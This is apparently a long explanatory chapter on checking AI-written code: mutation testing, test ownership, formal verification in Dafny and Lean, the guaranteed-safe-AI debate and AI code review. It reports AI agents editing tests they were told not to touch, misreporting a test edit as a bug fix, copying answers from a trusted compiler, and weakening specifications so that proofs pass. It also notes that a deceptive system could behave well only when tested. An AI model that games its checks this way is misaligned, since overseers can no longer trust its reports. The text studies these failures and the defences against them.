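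**Mutation testing** checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate mistakes in working code, one at a time, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that make at least one test fail. Mutants that behave exactly like the original don't count, since no test could detect them.

Suppose the refund function now includes the approval check. The shop has its three original tests: a $20 refund without approval, a refused $50 refund on a $40 order, and a $600 refund with a manager's approval. The table shows which of six mutants these tests catch, first alone and then with two more tests.

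| Deliberate mistake | Three original tests | Plus: refuse $600 without approval | Plus: allow $500 without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the approval check | missed | caught | caught |
| Raise the limit from $500 to $5,000 | missed | caught | caught |
| Require approval at exactly $500 | missed | missed | caught |
| Refuse small refunds without approval | caught | caught | caught |
| Refuse large refunds that a manager approved | caught | caught | caught |
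| Delete the check against the payment | caught | caught | caught |
| **Mutation score** | **3/6 = 50%** | **5/6 = 83%** | **6/6 = 100%** |

Each missed mutant points to a test that the shop should add. But a perfect score shows only that the tests catch the tool's changes to existing code. The function has no check for earlier refunds that the tool could change, so it can get a perfect score and still pay out twice on the $80 order.

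**Comparison with a trusted version.** If a reliable program already does the same job, the tester can run both on the same inputs and investigate every difference. Nobody has to work out the expected results by hand, so the tester can try far more inputs. For example, this C program is invalid because `break` is only allowed inside a loop or a `switch` statement:

```
int main() { break; return 0; }
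```

The C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote accepts some invalid programs that GCC, a long-established C compiler, rejects. Almost all of its failures on SpecBench's held-out tests were of this kind. Its developers' tests had contained only valid programs, so they never revealed this flaw.

The shop could compare a rewritten refund function with the old one on last year's requests. This would catch accidental changes, but it would also flag intended ones, and it would miss any mistake that both versions share. The agent should not have access to the trusted version while it works, since it may otherwise copy the answers. The agent that memorized its compiler tests got the answers by running GCC.

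### Who owns the tests

The tests should be controlled by someone who is responsible for the software's behavior but doesn't write the code. At the shop, the manager who sets the refund policy would decide what the correct results are, and a tester would turn them into tests. If whoever writes the code can also edit the tests, a pass shows only that the code and the tests agree, which that person or AI can achieve by changing either one.

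Telling an agent not to edit the tests isn't enough. On one set of ImpossibleBench tasks, more than 79% of the violations by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to tests they had been told not to change. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Qwen3.7-Plus edited the test file 18 times and once reported an edit as a bug fix. Agents can also damage tests without trying to cheat. In EvilGenie, Gemini sometimes deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up.

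Zhong and colleagues compared two technical restrictions. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but not from writing special cases for particular tests. Hiding the tests reduced violations to almost zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks, probably because visible tests contain details that the written description leaves out.

A team can get most of both benefits by keeping three sets of tests. The agent writes and changes the first set freely. The second set belongs to the owner, and the agent can read and run it but not change it. The owner keeps the third set where the agent can't reach it, and runs it on a clean copy of the finished code with the original tests restored. The owner shouldn't copy expected results from the agent's program, or any mistakes in the program will become requirements.

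The owner's tests can be wrong too, so the agent needs a way to object. When *ImpossibleBench* gave agents the option to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The agent can propose a correction, but the owner should decide whether to make it.

If the owner shows the agent a failed held-out test so that it can fix the problem, the agent can fit the next version of the code to that test, which is then no longer an independent check. The owner has to move that test to the visible set and write a new held-out one.

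## Proving that code meets its specification

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Unlike testing, this covers every allowed input. Few programmers have used it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to verification taking much more human labour than programming.

### A proof of one short function

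The function below returns the largest number in a list. The language is Dafny, in which programmers write the specification and the code together.

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
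  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition. The caller must guarantee that the list `a` contains at least one number. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which require that the result `m` occur in the list and that no number in the list be greater than `m`. (`|a|` is the length of the list, `a[k]` is the number at position k, counting from 0, and `==>` means "implies".) The code goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in `m`.

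The `invariant` lines have no effect when the program runs. They are loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass through it. A list can have any length, so nobody could check each pass separately. Invariants let a proof deal with all the passes at once:

1. Before the loop, `m` is the first number and `i` is 1. The list has at least one number, so `i` is within its limits. `m` came from the list, and the only number before position 1 is `m` itself.
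2. Now suppose that the invariants hold before some pass, and call the next number x. If x is greater than `m`, the code sets `m` to x. This new `m` is in the list, and it exceeds all the earlier numbers because they were no greater than the old `m`. If x is not greater than `m`, then `m` stays the same and is still at least as large as every number so far, including x. Either way, the invariants hold again once `i` has gone up by one.
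3. The loop ends when `i` is no longer less than the length of the list. The invariants don't allow `i` to exceed the length, so the two are equal. No number before position `i` is greater than `m`, and this now means no number in the whole list. Both postconditions hold.
4. The loop does end, because the difference between the length and `i` falls by one in each pass and can't go below zero.

None of these steps depends on a particular list, so the proof covers every list. Textbooks write such a claim as {P} C {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds before the program C runs, the postcondition Q holds when it finishes.

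Dafny passes most of this reasoning to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. For step 2, the solver looks for a counterexample, such as an earlier number e with e ≤ m, x > m and e > x. No such numbers exist, because the first two conditions make e smaller than x. If the programmer leaves out the last invariant, Dafny rejects the function even though the code is correct, because it can no longer show that the loop establishes the postcondition. A failed verification may therefore mean that the code has a bug or only that an annotation is missing.

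In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Anyone can check the finished proof again. By contrast, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when Verus, a solver-based verifier for the language Rust, passes a program, nobody can re-check that result outside Verus.

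A proof is no better than its postconditions. If the programmer deletes the second `ensures` line, the result only has to occur in the list, and Dafny accepts this:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
}
```

The proof is valid, but the program always returns the first number, so for [3,7,5] it returns 3. Keeping only the other postcondition would be no better, because a program could then ignore minus signs, add up all the numbers and return 15. A bad precondition can be even worse. If it requires a list with fewer than zero numbers, no list qualifies, and every program passes.

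### Why no checker works for every program

Dafny needed three invariants for a very short loop. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a checker that needs no hints and gives the right answer about every program. The theorem applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes. If two programs return the same result or both run forever on every input, then either both have the property or both lack it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

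Returning the largest number of every non-empty list is such a property. Suppose somebody had a checker for it that always gave the right answer. Take any program Q, with its input fixed, and write:

```
def candidate(a):
    run(Q)
    return max(a)
```

`candidate` returns the right number if Q eventually stops, and never returns if Q runs forever. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

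Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right. It allows proofs about particular programs, such as the proof of `Max`, and it allows tools like Dafny, which sometimes fails to verify a correct program. Programmers can also write code that is easy to prove correct, and a team can reject any program that comes without a proof. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop. It also assumes unlimited memory, so in principle one could check a real computer by going through every state it can be in. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, so this is rarely practical.

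### How well AI writes verified code

Since no tool can find every proof, somebody has to supply the invariants and other hints. Bursuc and colleagues call producing both code and proof from a formal specification vericoding. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Each of nine models had five attempts at a task, or ten for the hardest arithmetic, and received the error messages after each failure. An attempt succeeded if the verifier accepted it and a script found no forbidden shortcuts. The headline success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean are the shares of tasks that at least one model solved.

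Newer benchmarks use harder problems from programming contests. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,006 of them in Rust and gave each model one attempt. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a plain-language description for 97.5% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 57.2%, but it could seldom supply the proof. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) translated 250 contest problems into Dafny and built a system that returns the verifier's error messages to the model for up to 20 rounds. Serbanuta and colleagues at the company Asymptotic then restated the VeriContest problems in Lean, where Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems.

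| Experiment | Language | What the AI wrote | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 | Dafny | code and proof | 5 to 10 | 67.5% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, GPT-5 | Rust with Verus | code and proof | 5 to 10 | 30.9% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, GPT-5 | Lean | code and proof | 5 to 10 | 17.9% |
| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Rust with Verus | proof | 1 | 13.8% |
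| Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Rust with Verus | specification, code and proof | 1 | 6.8% |
| Breen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 alone | Dafny | code and proof | 1 | 11.6% |
| Breen and colleagues, AxDafny | Dafny | code and proof | up to 20 | 56.4% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 | Lean | proof | up to 40 | 100% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, the models and the number of attempts all differ. The rate on the VeriContest problems rose from 13.8% to 100% in five months, but Asymptotic's agents could run Lean as often as they liked between official checks and could consult proofs they had already completed. For a closer comparison, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts. Both the newer model and the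 chance to revise seem to matter. Opus 5.5 may have seen the published Verus proofs in training, though no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

Asymptotic verifies code for customers, so it has an interest in the result, but it reports a strikingly low median cost of $1.20 and median time of 3.4 minutes per proof. Small models have also improved quickly. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of those it tried, while Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

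Much of the improvement seems to depend on letting models reason at length. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) repeated part of the vericoding benchmark in Lean with the models' reasoning switched off. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 24.6% of the tasks, and closed American models gained only 0.7 to 4.0 percentage points over their predecessors. How a system combines its tools also matters. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that a hybrid method raised success on a set of Lean tasks from 15% to 55%, though the successes include tasks in which the system disproved the statement.

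Most of these programs are short. In a larger project, as *Vero* (2026) explains, a proof about one function may depend on facts about several others, and a change to one can invalidate proofs throughout the project. Agents are nevertheless starting to work on proofs about larger software. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel on proofs about xv6, a small operating system for teaching. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results will carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

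### Keeping the statement fixed

A model that can't prove a statement may replace it with one it can prove. It might weaken a postcondition, redefine a term so that the condition always holds, or tell the verifier to assume a difficult step. If asked to verify existing code, it might edit the code, so that the proof is about a different program. The verifier then accepts a proof of a different claim from the one requested, much as a test runner passes code whose author has edited the tests to make them pass.

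The main defence is to fix the statement before the model starts and keep a copy that the model can't change. In Asymptotic's system, an agent may fill in only the proof. The system accepts a proof if the rest of the file is byte-for-byte identical to the original and Lean reports that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It then checks the proof again in a clean copy of the project. An agent can also return a theorem as false, with a reason, which gives it an alternative to cheating.

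Partial comparisons are riskier. Breen and colleagues check that the file still contains all the original conditions and search it for commands that bypass the verifier. Those checks alone could miss a redefined term or an added precondition that no input meets. This is one reason their system also has a language model review the file. When they scored the contest problems, they required the specification and its definitions to be unchanged.

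When the task includes writing the code, a model may legitimately choose a program that is easy to prove, but that program can still disappoint the user. AxDafny produced verified programs for 127 of the 200 easy and medium contest problems. When Breen and colleagues translated them into Python and ran the contests' own tests, only 38 passed. The other 89 failed only because they ran out of time or memory. Part of the slowness came from the translation, but the specifications also set no limit on speed. *Vero* likewise found agents replacing algorithms that were hard to verify with simpler ones that met the same specification.

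Holding the specification fixed doesn't help if it was wrong to begin with. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Xie and colleagues tested postconditions on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 that were incomplete, even though human experts had already reviewed the specifications. One belonged to a function that finds the first and last positions of a number in a list and returns −1 for each if the number is absent. The postcondition accepted the positions −9 and −8.

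### What a proof assumes

Suppose the shop proves that its refund function never sends more than $500 unless `is_manager(approved_by)` is true. Customers' money is safe from large unapproved refunds only if several other things are true:

- The specification matches what the shop wants. A large project can reduce the number of specifications that people have to trust. In the xv6 work, if the specifications of two parts of the system conflict, Rocq rejects the proof about the whole. People still have to judge the final theorem.
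- The verifier is correct, as is any translation that it relies on. Asymptotic's proofs are about Lean versions of Rust programs. To check the translation, the company ran 105 of the programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences. For 27 problems, it first had to re-encode part of the code or specification, for example by replacing a decimal square root with a whole-number one. Tests and reviews supported most of these changes, so the link between the proof and the original code rests partly on tests.
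- The compiler preserves the program's meaning. A proof about source code doesn't cover a mistake that the compiler introduces. Researchers have built compilers with proofs of their own, but few programmers use them.
- The hardware works as expected. A faulty memory chip could change $50 to $5,000 after the check. Even a proof that includes a model of the processor assumes that the actual processor matches the model.
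- The surroundings match the model in the proof. The staff database must list the right managers, no other program may be able to send refunds, and no clerk may be using a manager's password.

A proof can't make the staff database accurate, but verification is still worthwhile when some of these assumptions are uncertain. If the shop has proved the function correct and a large refund goes out without approval, its engineers can look for the cause among the assumptions. They can also test some assumptions directly, for instance by trying to send a refund from another program.

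### Extending proof to the safety of AI systems

For an AI system that acts in the world, the most difficult assumption is the model of its surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless want developers of powerful AI to provide quantitative guarantees of safety. Their proposal has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks the AI or its outputs against both. The result may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will.

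Advocates of formal proof argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Engineers faced a comparable problem with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

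Dalrymple and his co-authors argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. When ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, so useful guarantees need very accurate models or short periods of operation.

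They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside a trained network, where nobody could inspect it, and a guarantee needs a model that people have reason to trust. They are more convincing when they reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

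Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not physical events. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain faults in the code but didn't guarantee that the rover would land. He cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Likewise, no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

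Dickson thinks that the most serious threats from AI are even harder to model. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a proof that a DNA-making machine was safe, its buyer would have to check that their machine matched the one in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimates that the missing biology would take "a thousand years of progress".

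According to some replies, Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the 2024 paper makes. He writes that advocates expect to guarantee failure rates of 0%, but Martinez Suñe notes that the paper allows a specification to set a probability of harm. A commenter on Dickson's post adds that the proposals ask narrower questions, such as whether a machine can make certain known pathogens. That is much easier to verify because the specification can list DNA sequences instead of defining harm, though it doesn't cover any pathogen missing from the list.

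Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more, rather than an exact description. For example, a model might include only the constraint that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the system is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to predict the actual one or know every detail of the starting conditions. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model and switch to a more cautious controller if they differ.

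Ammann's example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The rubber on the bat was hard to model, but three extra springs represented it well enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot shows that a rough model can support good performance, but it does not provide a guarantee because, as she acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the simplification's error.

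One commenter on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations of this kind are feasible, and thought a monitor would be pointless if people had a guarantee. The second criticism is unfair, because Ammann's guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor is meant to detect when the model is wrong. But the monitor helps only if it detects the error while the cautious controller can still prevent the harm. This may work for a robot, but it is little help once an AI has released dangerous information.

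The proofs that AI wrote in 2026 don't settle the dispute. Dickson already expected AI to help prove theorems, but doubted that it would soon help as much with modelling the world and specifying what counts as harm. In Asymptotic's work, AI agents proved the theorems and helped restate the specifications, but the specifications came from the benchmark and were about programs that Lean can represent. Ammann expects AI to speed up the modelling too, but a result on contest problems is little evidence for that. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

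Engineers could prove that the code running a trained network does its arithmetic correctly, but this wouldn't show whether the network's advice is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues would allow the network to remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs. Any assurance of safety then depends entirely on the world model and the specification. They acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice proves harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A rule against giving advice that the AI believes to be harmful would avoid this problem, but checking compliance would require a reliable way to find out what the network believes.

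The two sides therefore disagree most about systems that deal with people. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a chatbot's answer, it includes harmful acts, and the verifier could approve almost nothing. With a smaller set, somebody has to show that people will stay within it.

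## Reviewing a change and deciding whether to accept it

Tests and proofs provide evidence about a change, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. Most teams decide through code review. The author submits a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines it adds and removes, and a reviewer approves it, asks for corrections or turns it down. Review is often the last chance to catch a problem that no test or specification covers. In METR's study, for instance, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests.

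AI authorship makes review harder. A reviewer who finds an odd line in a colleague's code can ask why it's there. A reviewer can ask a language model too, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) warns that the model's account of its reasoning may be made up. Reviewers also learn which colleagues rush and which parts of the code each one knows well. A model writes every line with the same apparent confidence, as JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out, so the text doesn't show which parts are less reliable.

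Taking more care doesn't seem to solve this. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as AI-written. The developers looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements gave no sign of a more thorough review. The researchers concluded that reviewers need instructions on how to review AI-written code, beyond advice to be extra careful.

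### A review in five steps

Suppose the shop asks an agent to let clerks refund part of an order, and the agent's pull request changes 14 files. A reviewer can work through it in this order:

1. Read the request before the code. The reviewer writes down what the change should do (a clerk can refund any amount up to what remains of the payment) and what must stay the same (refunds above $500 still need a manager).
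2. Compare the change with its permitted scope. The refund code, its tests and the refund form belong in the list of changed files. If the list also includes the staff database or a new library, the reviewer asks the agent to remove those changes or submit them separately.
3. Inspect changes to tests and safeguards before the rest of the code. If the agent has deleted a test, altered an expected result or raised a limit, a clean test run means less.
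4. Run the code in a clean copy of the project with the owner's original tests, and try at least one request that it should refuse.
5. Record what nobody checked, such as refunds in other currencies.

Reading the request first gives the reviewer a standard that doesn't come from the code's author. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to Selenium, a tool that automates web browsers. One condition in the code was wrong, but the comment beside it and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. Every AI model that reviewed the change accepted the condition. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, one model treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. People can make the same mistake, and the eye-tracking study found that seeing the prompt behind a piece of code helped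 reviewers check whether it did what was intended.

A narrow scope makes the later steps easier. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Earlier research found that people also review large changes less effectively. An agent can easily split its work into smaller pull requests, so a reviewer has good reason to ask for that.

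In this study, AI reviewers ran the code they were reviewing in only about 8% of their steps. But running the code can expose faults that are hard to see by reading it. For example, Claude Opus 5 reviewed a change to yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos, by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the new code on some of them. The code found a video's identifier on only two of the nine livestream pages Claude tried.

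### OpenAI's AI reviewer

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every pull request inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it as part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025, the reviewer was also checking more than 100,000 pull requests a day for outside users.

Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. OpenAI gave its reviewer access to all the files in the repository and let it run code. In the company's tests, this helped GPT-5 find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved the results further.

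The team had to choose between precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are right, and recall, the share of real faults that it finds. A reviewer that reports every suspicion has high recall, but its users soon stop reading. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. It wants the reviewer to make the comments with the highest expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

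Suppose a fault in the shop's code would cost $500, checking a comment takes $20 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm does another $50 of damage, for example because the programmer changes code that was right. A finding that is 80% likely to be right is worth 0.8 × $500 − $20 − 0.2 × $50 = $370, so the reviewer should report it. A finding that is 5% likely to be right is worth 0.05 × $500 − $20 − 0.95 × $50 = −$42.50, so the reviewer should not report it. With these costs, a finding is worth reporting if it is at least 13% likely to be right.

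The answer changes when the possible harm is larger. Suppose the 5% finding is that clerks can get around the manager's approval, which would cost the shop $12,000. Reporting it is then worth $532.50, so the reviewer should do so. Favoring precision makes sense for everyday code, but a team should tell its reviewer to report weaker suspicions about payments, permissions or safeguards. OpenAI lets teams adjust this balance by writing instructions for each project.

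Checking can also take more work than it seems to. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that she had several times thought a Codex comment on her code was wrong, and found only after an hour's work that it was right. But *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that language models frequently judge correct code to have failed its requirements.

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests. These figures don't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because an author may ignore a correct comment or make a needless change to satisfy a wrong one. They also don't show how many faults remained in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that got no comment.

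In a separate experiment, Trębacz and colleagues tested a new reviewer with different computation budgets on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. Even with a small budget, the new reviewer found many of the serious ones. But as the budget shrank, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The team suggests that faults in AI-written code may be harder to verify. A company that cuts its reviewer's computation budget may therefore lose the most recall on AI-written code. The experiment included only known problems, so it can't show what else a larger budget would have found.

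### AI reviewers in 2026

AI code reviewers have spread quickly and improved. GitHub, the largest host of shared code, reports in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its Copilot tool does more than one in five code reviews on the site.

Yang and colleagues measured this with 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects. They had an AI agent review the pull request that had introduced each bug, without telling the agent that a bug existed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. The agent's five most serious findings included the bug for 47.7% of the bugs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9% with Claude Opus 5, released about five months later. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

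The benchmark doesn't count false alarms. Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and the researchers checked only whether one of them was the known bug. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. On private code from a large company, the agents' scores were up to 25.5% lower, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project to find. The six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%.

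AI reviewers do fairly well on security when they know where the change is. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) gave agents 265 changes that had each introduced a security flaw. Grok 4.6 found 207 of the flaws (78.1%), and 23 were missed by every agent. Two agents as good as Grok 4.6 would have both missed only about 13 if their misses had been unrelated.

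### When author and reviewer make the same mistakes

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. The company watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, and reported in 2025 that the reviewer was still about as effective on Codex's code as on people's. Using one model for both can be a problem even without evasion, because a model that misinterprets a request when it writes the code may misinterpret it again when it reviews the code.

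A second check helps most when it catches faults the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults get past both, compared with 30% if they miss the same faults.

Software engineers studied this problem long before AI wrote code. One way to make a critical program more reliable is to have several teams write it separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But several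 versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected this because people tend to make the same mistakes on the harder parts of a problem.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still helped, as a single version failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three failed on 131.

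Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among versions from different models achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% when all the versions came from one model. Better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

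These voting experiments probably make a second reviewer look less useful than it is. A vote fails whenever most of the voters are wrong, but in a review one correct objection can be enough if somebody recognises it as correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

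Direct tests suggest that a reviewer's ability matters at least as much as whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review and correct both sets without running any code.

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
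|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse. No combination beat Claude working alone. However, the reviewer in this experiment could overwrite the solution. A reviewer that could only comment would have done less damage, because the author or a person could have rejected its mistakes.

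Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from that model's ability rather than from mixing models. The study is a small preprint by one author, who excluded some earlier records because he couldn't confirm their source. Yang and colleagues found no advantage in combining three reviews from different models over three from the same one.

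Human and AI reviewers seem to complement each other. Yang and colleagues designed their benchmark so that people had caught 50% of the bugs. Opus 5 caught 71.9%, and together they caught 82.1%. People were better at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI agents were better at finding severe bugs. Opus 5 was still more likely to miss a bug if people had missed it, finding 64.2% of those bugs compared with 79.6% of the ones people had caught.

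### How much people can still review

People can add this second view only if they have time to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose head of technology asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

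The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half, and these approvals leave no record of what the reviewer checked.

The company's engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that many defects never lead to a reversal and that reversals give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. The evidence also comes from only one company, which had unusually generous access to AI tools.

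Pull requests from a wider range of developers show a smaller decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those with no detectable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. For accounts that submit unusually many pull requests, the review rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap.

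Surveys give a more alarming picture, but the companies behind them sell products that address the problem. Sonar, which sells code-review software, found that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-written code, yet fewer than half say they review it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reports that 38% of the same developers say AI-written code takes more effort to review than a colleague's. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that TestMu AI, which sells testing tools, found that 81% of software teams had merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand.

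TestMu AI also found that 29% of teams that used a second AI model to judge code were shipping code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. Teams with too much code to read have more reason to use an AI reviewer, so this difference doesn't show that AI review makes teams careless. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found signs in its interviews that growing numbers of pull requests lead people to adopt AI reviewers.

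### What gets past all the checks

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes and 100 of them are faulty. Its tests catch 60 of the faulty changes. An AI reviewer catches half of the remaining 40, and a human reviewer catches half of the remaining 20, so 10 faulty changes get through.

The result depends on how well each check finds the faults that earlier checks missed, which may differ from how well it does alone. Suppose the team tries its AI reviewer on all 100 faulty changes and it catches 50. If 42 of those are among the 60 that the tests catch, the reviewer adds only 8. It has caught half of all the faults but only 20% of the 40 that the tests missed. This leaves 32 faulty changes for the human reviewer, who misses 16 of them.

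The third row of the table assumes that people review only 68% of changes, as at the company that He and colleagues studied, and that the faults are spread evenly.

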